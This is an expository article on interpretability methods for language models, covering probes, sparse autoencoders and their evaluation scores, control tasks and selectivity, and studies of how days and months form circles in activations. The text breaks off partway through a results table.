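# Separating what a model computes from what its input data already contains

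## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the problem they share

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it works with a network's internal activations, the numbers the network produces on the way from input to output. These numbers carry a good deal of information about a model's computations, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a raw list of them is opaque to a human reader. Researchers therefore build tools that turn activations into something a person can judge, such as a label or a short list of concepts. Probes and sparse autoencoders are two widely used examples.

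Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research with nearer-term uses in safety, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anyone using such a monitor has to infer what the model is doing from patterns in its activations.

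### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The literature on probes also distinguishes a word type, the word in the abstract, from a word token, one occurrence of it. "The dog saw the cat" has five word tokens and four word types.

The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding to get a vector, or list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the layers. The model computes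 its prediction of the next token from the last layer's output. The weights are the adjustable numbers that govern all these steps. They start out random, and training changes them to improve the predictions.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input token. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers each. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each. A text of twenty tokens produces 520 activations in Gemma, counting one per layer for each token.

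In symbols,

$$h = f(x)$$

where $x$ is the input text, $h$ is the activation, and $f$ stands for everything the network does between the input and the chosen layer. The architecture and the weights together fix $f$. After training $f$ no longer changes, and the same $x$ always gives the same $h$. In models that process text from left to right, $h$ depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, draw out a consequence: the number of different activations possible near the start of a text is limited. Directly after the marker that opens the sequence, there can be at most one per vocabulary item.

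### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents parts of speech. The researcher takes sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the model and stores the activation for each word. The researcher then trains the classifier on some of these activations and their tags, and measures how often it predicts the right tag for the rest.

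The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each possible label. Multiplying a row by $h$ and adding the matching entry of $b$ gives that label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each label thus has its own direction in the space of activations, and its score depends on how far $h$ extends along that direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stress that such a probe has no effect on the model's training. It measures only how well flat boundaries separate the classes at a given layer. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

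A multilayer probe puts a further step in between:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this nonlinearity lets a multilayer probe combine information in ways a linear probe can't. For example, one coordinate of $h$ might record whether a word has a capital letter, and another whether it opens a sentence. No linear probe on those two coordinates can pick out the words for which exactly one of the two holds, because no straight line separates them from the others. A multilayer probe can, but it does so by computing the combination itself, which the network may never have done.

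A complex enough probe can make probing uninformative. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, which accompanies a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, compares this to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures. The classifier's success doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images. Similarly, if an activation preserves the whole sentence, a complex enough probe can recover any property from it that could be recovered from the sentence itself.

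### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can test only for properties that someone has labeled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set called its dictionary.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why researchers wanted sparse autoencoders. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of analysis. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be any size. For Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations,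 one common size is 16,384 vectors.

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

In the basic design $\sigma$ is ReLU. The decoder then builds a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors $d_j$, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

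Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. It has its own dictionary vector $d_j$ and fires on an input when its $z_j$ is above zero. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" has several meanings. For example, it can mean a feature of the activations, which need not be a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

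$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty on the total amount of firing, weighted by $\lambda$. Designers fix the length of the dictionary vectors because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every $z_j$ smaller and every $d_j$ longer. Some later designs control sparsity more directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

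A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. A dictionary that contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ reconstructs the activation $(3, 4)$ exactly as $3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1)$, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. If the dictionary also contains $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one like the others, five times this vector gives the same activation with one latent firing instead of two, and the penalty drops to $5\lambda$. If activations in this direction come up often, the loss is lower with a dictionary vector reserved for them, whether the network treats the direction as one thing or as a combination of two.

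Researchers now dispute whether a learned dictionary is the right unit of analysis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that the MLP neurons themselves are sparse and easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue on practical grounds that neurons, unlike SAEs and probes, need no further training or labels.

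### Four scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can check a probe against its labels, but they have nothing equivalent for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because nobody knows the true features of a language model. The field relies on proxy measures instead, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of these measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) identifies four kinds of score that earlier work took as evidence that SAEs learn a model's true features.

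Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over activations and $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE could in theory score perfectly on any measure of this type and still give no insight. With unlimited width and only one latent firing at a time, it could simply store one dictionary vector for every activation.

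A latent's auto-interpretability score is how accurately a language model can use a written description of the latent to predict where it fires. The language model first reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then receives new passages, some that make the latent fire and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which are which.

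Sparse probing again uses labelled data. For a concept such as positive sentiment, the evaluator compares each latent's average value on positive and negative examples and keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference. The evaluator then trains a linear probe to predict the label from those latents alone. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $k = 1$, where high accuracy means that a single latent correlates with the concept.

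Causal editing tests whether changing the latents changes the model's output as intended. The usual test is RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models). For example, an evaluator might try to change which country the model places Paris in without changing the language it says people speak there. The evaluator encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, which replaces the original in the network, and the model completes its sentence. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how well the other attributes are preserved.

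Explained variance compares activations with their reconstructions, while auto-interpretability and sparse probing compare latents with text or labels on text. Of these four evaluations, only causal editing runs the rest of the network on the changed activations.

### Four possible sources of a pattern

Probes and SAEs both take a collection of activations and return a pattern, such as a direction that separates nouns from verbs or a latent that fires on legal language. Because $h = f(x)$ and the tool adds a step of its own, such a pattern can have four sources.

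- The input data may contain it already. Some words are far more common than others, and certain words tend to follow one another. These input statistics exist whether or not anyone trains a network on the text, and they carry over into $h$ because $h$ depends on $x$.
- The architecture may produce it. An embedding table gives each vocabulary item a vector of its own even when the entries are random, and the residual stream carries that vector upwards through the layers.
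- Training may have produced it. The pattern then reflects learned computation, meaning processing that the network does because of training and that an untrained network of the same shape does not do. This is usually what the researcher hopes to have found.
- The reading tool may have produced it. A probe has weights fitted to the labels, and an SAE has a dictionary fitted to a loss that favours sparse sums for any set of vectors whatever.

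*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the model, and the model's training data. A single accuracy figure, such as 90 per cent, therefore reflects all four. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, many English words nearly always take the same tag. If the activation merely lets the probe identify the word, the probe can learn each word's usual tag from the labels, and its accuracy will be high even if the network does nothing with grammar.

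*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the resulting error as a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. A researcher finds that a concept can be linearly decoded from a network's activations and reports that the network computes it. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

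The sources are harder to tell apart because they also mix. A network trained on text learns some of the statistics of that text, so a pattern in the data may also be present in the weights.

### A latent that fires on one word

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires only on the word "Thursday". Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, call such latents single-token features. Their working definition uses the twenty tokens that activate a latent most strongly. The gap between the two highest activations must be at least 30 per cent of the highest, one word and its variants must make up at least 60 per cent of the twenty tokens, and the token must be a complete word.

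The Thursday latent would do well on most of the scores. Anyone could predict its behaviour almost perfectly from the explanation "fires on the word Thursday". A probe on this latent alone would detect Thursdays without error, and the latent's dictionary vector would reduce the reconstruction error wherever the word occurs.

Yet a plain text search for "Thursday" would mark exactly the same positions as the latent, so the data alone can account for where it fires. The architecture helps, since "Thursday" has its own row in the embedding table, and so does the SAE's loss, which is lower when a frequent direction has its own dictionary vector. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that short, frequent token sequences make up so much of an SAE's training data that many latents reflect token statistics more than anything interesting inside the model. The model's training may also have contributed, perhaps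 by giving "Thursday" a vector that later layers use to predict a date. The latent would fire in the same places either way, so its firing pattern can't show whether training contributed.

Cho and colleagues choose single-token features because the vocabulary supplies a ground truth for checking whether a latent fires on the right word. That is a real advantage, but this ground truth is a fact about the text. Testing whether the network's training contributed to the latent requires a control, a comparison run in which one suspected source of the result is removed or randomised. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do this for probes by giving each word type a random label. For the Thursday latent, one could randomise the network's weights and train a new SAE on the resulting activations. If a latent for "Thursday" also appears there, a trained network isn't necessary to produce one.

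## When a structure in the activations belongs to the model

A January 2025 blog post, Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, separates features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help to explain the statistical structure of the activations at a particular layer. Features of the model are the ones that the network's own computations make use of. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a way to make each notion precise:

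- For the activations, find the decomposition that describes them in the fewest bits.
- For the model, draw a causal graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. Then find the decomposition that makes this graph simplest, with few edges and with separate modules for circuits that do different things.

Both are goals, and neither comes with a method for reaching it. An SAE is trained to find roughly the shortest description of the activations, and its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do.

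### The argument

A large body of text carries traces of everything that shaped it, so it contains far more statistical relationships than a finite network can learn to use. Because a layer's activations are a function of the input, $h = f(x)$, many of the unused relationships carry over into them. A method that looks for a compact description of one layer's activations will pick up these relationships along with the ones the network uses, and the activations alone don't show which are which. The method will also miss some of the structure of the network's computation, because that structure doesn't appear in any single layer. Apollo Research concludes that a method needs information about how the network uses its activations before it settles on a decomposition.

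How much this matters depends on how far the two decompositions differ in practice. Training might arrange the activations so that whatever the network uses also dominates their statistics, in which case the two would largely agree. The post relies mostly on small constructed examples, but it includes the empirical observation that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its training dataset. The network is the same in each case, so at least some of what the SAE captures must come from the data.

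### Four constructed examples

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, every pair $(x, y)$ lies on one complicated curve, but the network processes the numbers separately, for example by computing $g(x) + k(y)$. It would process a pair off the curve in the same way, so its computation doesn't depend on the curve. But the activations on this data still form a transformed copy of the curve. An SAE trained on them will use dictionary vectors to represent pieces of it, and a researcher may mistake those pieces for concepts.

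Even when the network uses a curve, an SAE may divide it differently from the way the network does. Suppose the activations lie on a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space, and the network's later layers use only 100 directions. The network might use 50 of these for a crucial 2 per cent of the curve and the other 50 for the rest. If an SAE covers the curve with 500 evenly spaced latents, each fires on 0.2 per cent of it. The crucial stretch then has only ten latents for its 50 directions, while the rest of the curve has about ten latents for each direction. The activations alone don't show which stretch is crucial.

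SAEs do cut real curves into pieces like this. Apollo Research mentions the vectors that encode a token's position in GPT-2 Small as one case. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another case, in which a language model's activations for words lie on a curve ordered by how well the words rhyme with "-ore". The essay lists 23 SAE latents that together reconstruct the curve. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and the word "Corporate", and none of the labels mentions rhyme.

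A third problem is that a dictionary may learn combinations of properties that later layers read separately. Suppose a layer represents four objects, a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Let each colour and each shape have its own unit vector, all at right angles, so that the activation for a red square is $r + s$. As with the activation $(3, 4)$ in the earlier example, one dictionary vector along the sum incurs a smaller penalty than two: a latent for "red square" incurs $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$, while separate latents for red and square incur $2\lambda$. A dictionary of the four combinations is the same size as a dictionary of two colours and two shapes, and both reconstruct every object perfectly, so the dictionary of combinations has the lower loss for any $\lambda > 0$, whatever later layers do.

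SAEs do not always favour combined latents, because separate ones are sometimes sparser. For example, a scene that contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing activates nine combined latents, when six separate ones would be enough. Apollo Research makes this point in the comments and adds that the network does not necessarily use the sparser dictionary.

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a related mismatch in Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the circuit that handles relative clauses, certain SAE latents marked a noun as singular or plural, but their top activating inputs suggested something more specific. The essay holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which a list of top activating inputs can miss.

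The remaining example concerns by-products of computation. Let an MLP layer with ten neurons approximate $x^2$:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i)$$

The activation is a vector of ten numbers, but the output depends only on how far that vector extends along $w$, so the nine directions at right angles to $w$ have no effect downstream. The direction that affects the output can differ from the one along which the activations vary most, even with three neurons. For example, the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ equals 0, 1, 4 and 9 at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$. Its output weights, scaled to length one, are about $(0.33, 0.67, 0.67)$. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 3, principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance in the activations, would first return about $(0.77, 0.59, 0.22)$, which is 37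 degrees from the output weights.

With a single output, a researcher could read $w$ off the weights. Apollo Research therefore scales the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap. A decomposition of this layer could produce many directions that look task-related, judging by the inputs that activate them, but later layers would use almost none of them.

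### Objections and replies

In the comments, one reader argued that a dictionary of combinations is not wrong. In the example, "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding up their effects on later layers gives the effect of "red". The reader added that such a dictionary would show researchers which human concepts the model represents, which would already be a great advance. Apollo Research replied that the same defence works for individual neurons. Neurons represent the activations without reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is a linear combination of them, yet few people would regard a list of neuron values as an explanation.

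The reply shows that containing the right information is too weak a standard. It does not settle the reader's other point, that people can often understand SAE latents. The right standard depends on the task. A monitor that flags red squares can use the combined latent, but predicting how the network will handle its first red triangle requires knowing whether the network has a separate direction for red.

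Another objection was that downstream effects can identify the useful features, because one can change a feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected. The reply was that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its downstream computations, so anyone who needs that information has accepted that the activations alone are not enough. An intervention may also fail to distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to it. Apollo Research considered methods that use several layers at once, such as transcoders, to be progress but not yet a solution.

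Other readers argued that features of the data are worth studying in their own right. They said a safety assessment has to describe the inputs as well as the network, because the same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. They also said a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so the activations are a sensible place to start. Apollo Research agreed that its argument wasn't conclusive, and pointed to the word "may" in the title.

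### Four claims of different strength

The two sides often have different claims in mind. Someone who reports a structure in a model's activations may mean any of the following:

- The structure is in the input data. Statistics computed from the data can show this without any network.
- The structure survives in the activations. A tool that finds it at some layer shows that the earlier layers have not destroyed it.
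- Training made the structure easier to read. This takes a comparison, for instance with the raw input or with an untrained network of the same shape.
- Later layers use the structure. To show this, a researcher has to change it inside the network and observe what happens to the computation.

A reader interested in features of the data only needs evidence that a structure in the input survives in the activations. A structure is a feature of the model, in Apollo's sense, only if later layers use it. The curve that played no part in computing $g(x) + k(y)$ is in the input and survives in the activations, but the evidence for those two claims would be equally strong if the network did use the curve.

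### Days and months on a circle

The days of the week and the months of the year are a hard case because researchers have evidence on all four claims, and it is mixed. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the dictionary vectors of SAEs by similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, one group held the days and another the months, each arranged in a circle in calendar order. An earlier post from Apollo Research identified the order as the part that needs explaining. The superposition hypothesis explains why a network packs many features into few dimensions, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

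Ordinary text already contains the order of the months. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took passages of Wikipedia and recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. January appeared more often with December and February than with August. When they applied PCA to the twelve columns for the months, the months formed a circle, even though no network was involved.

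Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

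$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Suppose that for two months this quantity depends only on the interval between them, counted round the year, so that $M_{ij} = c(i-j)$. Then for any whole number $k$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} c(i-j)\,\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

and the same holds with sine in place of cosine. Waves that fit a whole number of times into the year are therefore eigenvectors of the matrix. Since $c$ falls off smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest wave, $k = 1$, has the largest eigenvalue, apart from a constant that drops out when the mean is subtracted. The two leading coordinates of month $j$ are then proportional to $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$, which puts the twelve months on a circle in order.

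Embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and activations from Gemma-2-2B both matched the prediction. The theory covers only word embeddings, so for a full language model the evidence is that the shapes agree. The circle is also hard to remove from the data. Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months occur together, and the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Ten such words were enough to restore the order, so a control that alters only the obvious statistic may leave the structure in place.

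A prompt such as "The month of the year is January" contains one month and no co-occurrence statistics. The circle appears only when someone compares the activations from twelve prompts, so on prompts like these it has to come from the weights. With random embeddings, the months would have twelve unrelated vectors in no particular order. Training made the calendar order readable in the activations, and the model learned this order from a regularity in its training text, so "input statistics" and "learned" are both correct descriptions of the circle.

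Whether the circle appears also depends on training conditions. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress their word records into fewer dimensions. The months formed a circle when few dimensions were available, but with more dimensions and the same text, they moved towards directions at right angles to one another and the circle faded. Gemma goes beyond word statistics in one respect. In word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, but when the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months in Gemma becomes more circular from layer to layer.

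### Whether later layers use the circle

Goodfire takes the view that the geometry of the world reaches the network through its training data, and that the network then computes over this geometry. Arithmetic on dates seems a natural way to test this. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. But a model can represent the days and the months as circles without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has both circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of those about months, about what guessing would give.

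In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the same researchers took the activation for the named day or month, moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day or month. Later layers evidently use this plane to determine which day or month was named. This only requires them to distinguish seven or twelve positions, whatever order the positions are in.

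Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying part of the layer-18 activation from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. Copying in the opposite direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct at layer 18 even though both mean September.

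The model does most of the addition with 28 neurons in layer 18, which it also uses for ordinary sums. These neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths suited to decimal numbers, but not in a cycle of 12. The circle of months is present throughout at the position of the input month, but at the final position, where the model does the sum, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. Their result is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues if later layers read the input month from the circle's plane and convert it to a number before adding.

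Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as though the circle of weekdays recorded continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They then pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they used the difference between late and early prompts to find a direction off the circle, a push of the same size in that direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

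Steering steadily round the circle from an early layer changed the model's output in steps. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They are cautious about the steps because part of the effect comes from the output scores for the weekday names. The clock-time experiment doesn't depend on that measurement and is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the arcs as a record of the hour.

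Some networks do compute with a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in their data, so the inputs had no correlations that could produce a circle, but one formed anyway. The network still got 94 per cent of answers right when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the number embeddings, but only 3 per cent when they removed those directions.

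## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well at part-of-speech tagging just by recognising words and recalling their usual tags. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this risk with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network represents the language's words with only two symbols, so it does not distinguish R from S. But if the activations also identify each word, a probe can learn from the labels that certain words are R and others S. Its accuracy then rises, and the researcher no longer notices that the network treats R and S alike.

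Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They train a second probe of the same kind on the same activations, but with labels it can predict only by memorizing them.

### How to build a control task

Each control task copies the set of possible labels from a real task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English sentences with 45 tags. For every word type $v$ they drew one tag $C(v)$ at random, and every occurrence of the word then received that tag, whatever the sentence:

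$$y_i = C(x_i)$$

If "dog" is randomly assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. Tags are sampled according to their real frequencies, so a tag that is common in the real task is about as common in the control task.

Because the draw is random, no network can have learned the assignment beforehand. Because each word keeps its label, a probe that can identify the word can learn the label in training and apply it to new sentences. Words that never appeared in the probe's training data give it nothing to recall, and this sets a ceiling on the score:

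$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,g$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. If 97 per cent of the test tokens are familiar and guesses are right one time in ten, the ceiling is 97.3 per cent. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters reaches this ceiling by returning the training label for a known word and the most common label for an unknown one.

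Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, where the probe must find each word's grammatical parent. In "The dog saw the cat", the parent of "dog" is "saw". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random number wouldn't work, because position 12 doesn't exist in a five-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assign each word type one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. If "dog" gets the first rule and "cat" the second, "dog" is its own parent in every sentence and "cat" always attaches to the first word. The result need not form a grammatical tree, because the evaluation scores each word separately.

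### Results for probes of different sizes

The activations came from ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. On its first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was 21.6 points better on the random tags, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real ones is weak evidence of anything nonlinear in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, partly because a few very common words make up much of any English text.

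Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to limit memorisation without losing accuracy on the real task. When they shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe still tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly, but its control score fell to 80.6, which raised selectivity to 16.6. Ten units are evidently enough to represent the regularities behind 45 tags, while memorising a separate arbitrary fact about each word takes more. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 had a milder effect, giving 97.0 per cent accuracy on the tags and a selectivity of 33.0.

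Two other limits helped in some settings. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences made tagging probes more selective, which is expected if a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks at the right strength, but nothing indicated that strength in advance.

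Dropout was the most popular method at the time, but it did little to make multilayer probes more selective. It switches off random units during training so that a probe doesn't rely on quirks of its training examples. With 40 per cent dropout, the control score of the probe with one hidden layer rose from 92.8 to 93.4 per cent, and its selectivity fell to 4.1. The likely reason is that memorising words, unlike ordinary overfitting, also helps on new sentences. The random label of "dog" is the same in the test sentences as in the training sentences, so a method designed to improve performance on new sentences wouldn't discourage learning it. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging either.

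The dependency results are harder to interpret. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, found 89.0 per cent of parents and scored 82.4 on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the same probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3 per cent of parents and scored 93.0 on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. This negative score does not mean that the probe found no syntax, because a word's real parent changes position from sentence to sentence and one fixed fact about each word would not be enough to find it. The control task also has only three rules to memorise, compared with 45 tags in the other task, so selectivities from the two are not on a common scale. Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe may be the better choice for dependency edges.

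Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear and ten multilayer tagging probes. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often mistook singular names ending in "s", like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined two cues, that a word looks plural and that it is a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make. Pimentel and colleagues instead argue that, because the multilayer probes made fewer mistakes overall, a researcher who wants to know what information is present should use the strongest probe available.

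### Comparing the layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that this is because the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify words more easily there and recall their tags. If so, the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

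They tested both layers alongside an untrained contextualiser. This was a recurrent network with random weights, running on ELMo's own trained word vectors. It mixes in information from neighbouring words, but it has learned nothing about how to do so. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control scores in this table:

| Activations | Linear: tags | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: tags | One hidden layer: control | One hidden layer: selectivity |
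|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextualiser | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Tagging accuracy barely changes down the table, while control scores fall by 10.5 points for the linear probe and 7.3 for the probe with a hidden layer. On accuracy alone, layer 2 looks no better than the untrained contextualiser, and marginally worse when the probe has a hidden layer. But probes on layer 2 match that accuracy with less access to word identity. Hewitt and Liang infer that these probes must rely on something that emerged in the representation, and therefore that layer 2 does encode parts of speech.

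This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily follow. A control score measures how well a probe can recall an arbitrary label for every word, which is more than tagging requires. A probe might only need to recognise rough groups of words, such as those ending in "-ing", and these could remain easy to read after exact word identities have become harder to recover. The blog post is cautious about the recall explanation, saying that the result "merely reopens the question". For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2), although the paper describes layer 2 as more selective across all probes.

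### Where the control score comes from

The control scores in the table fall even though the probe and the random labels stay the same, so something in the activations must affect the scores. This counts against the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) encountered this problem in *Probing via Prompting*, where they used an unusual kind of probe.

Their method attaches no classifier to the activations. It gives GPT-2 a sentence, repeats the word in question and has the model predict a special token that stands for the tag. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. Li and colleagues compared this with a linear probe and a multilayer probe, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

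| Method | Trained: tags | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random: tags | Random: control |
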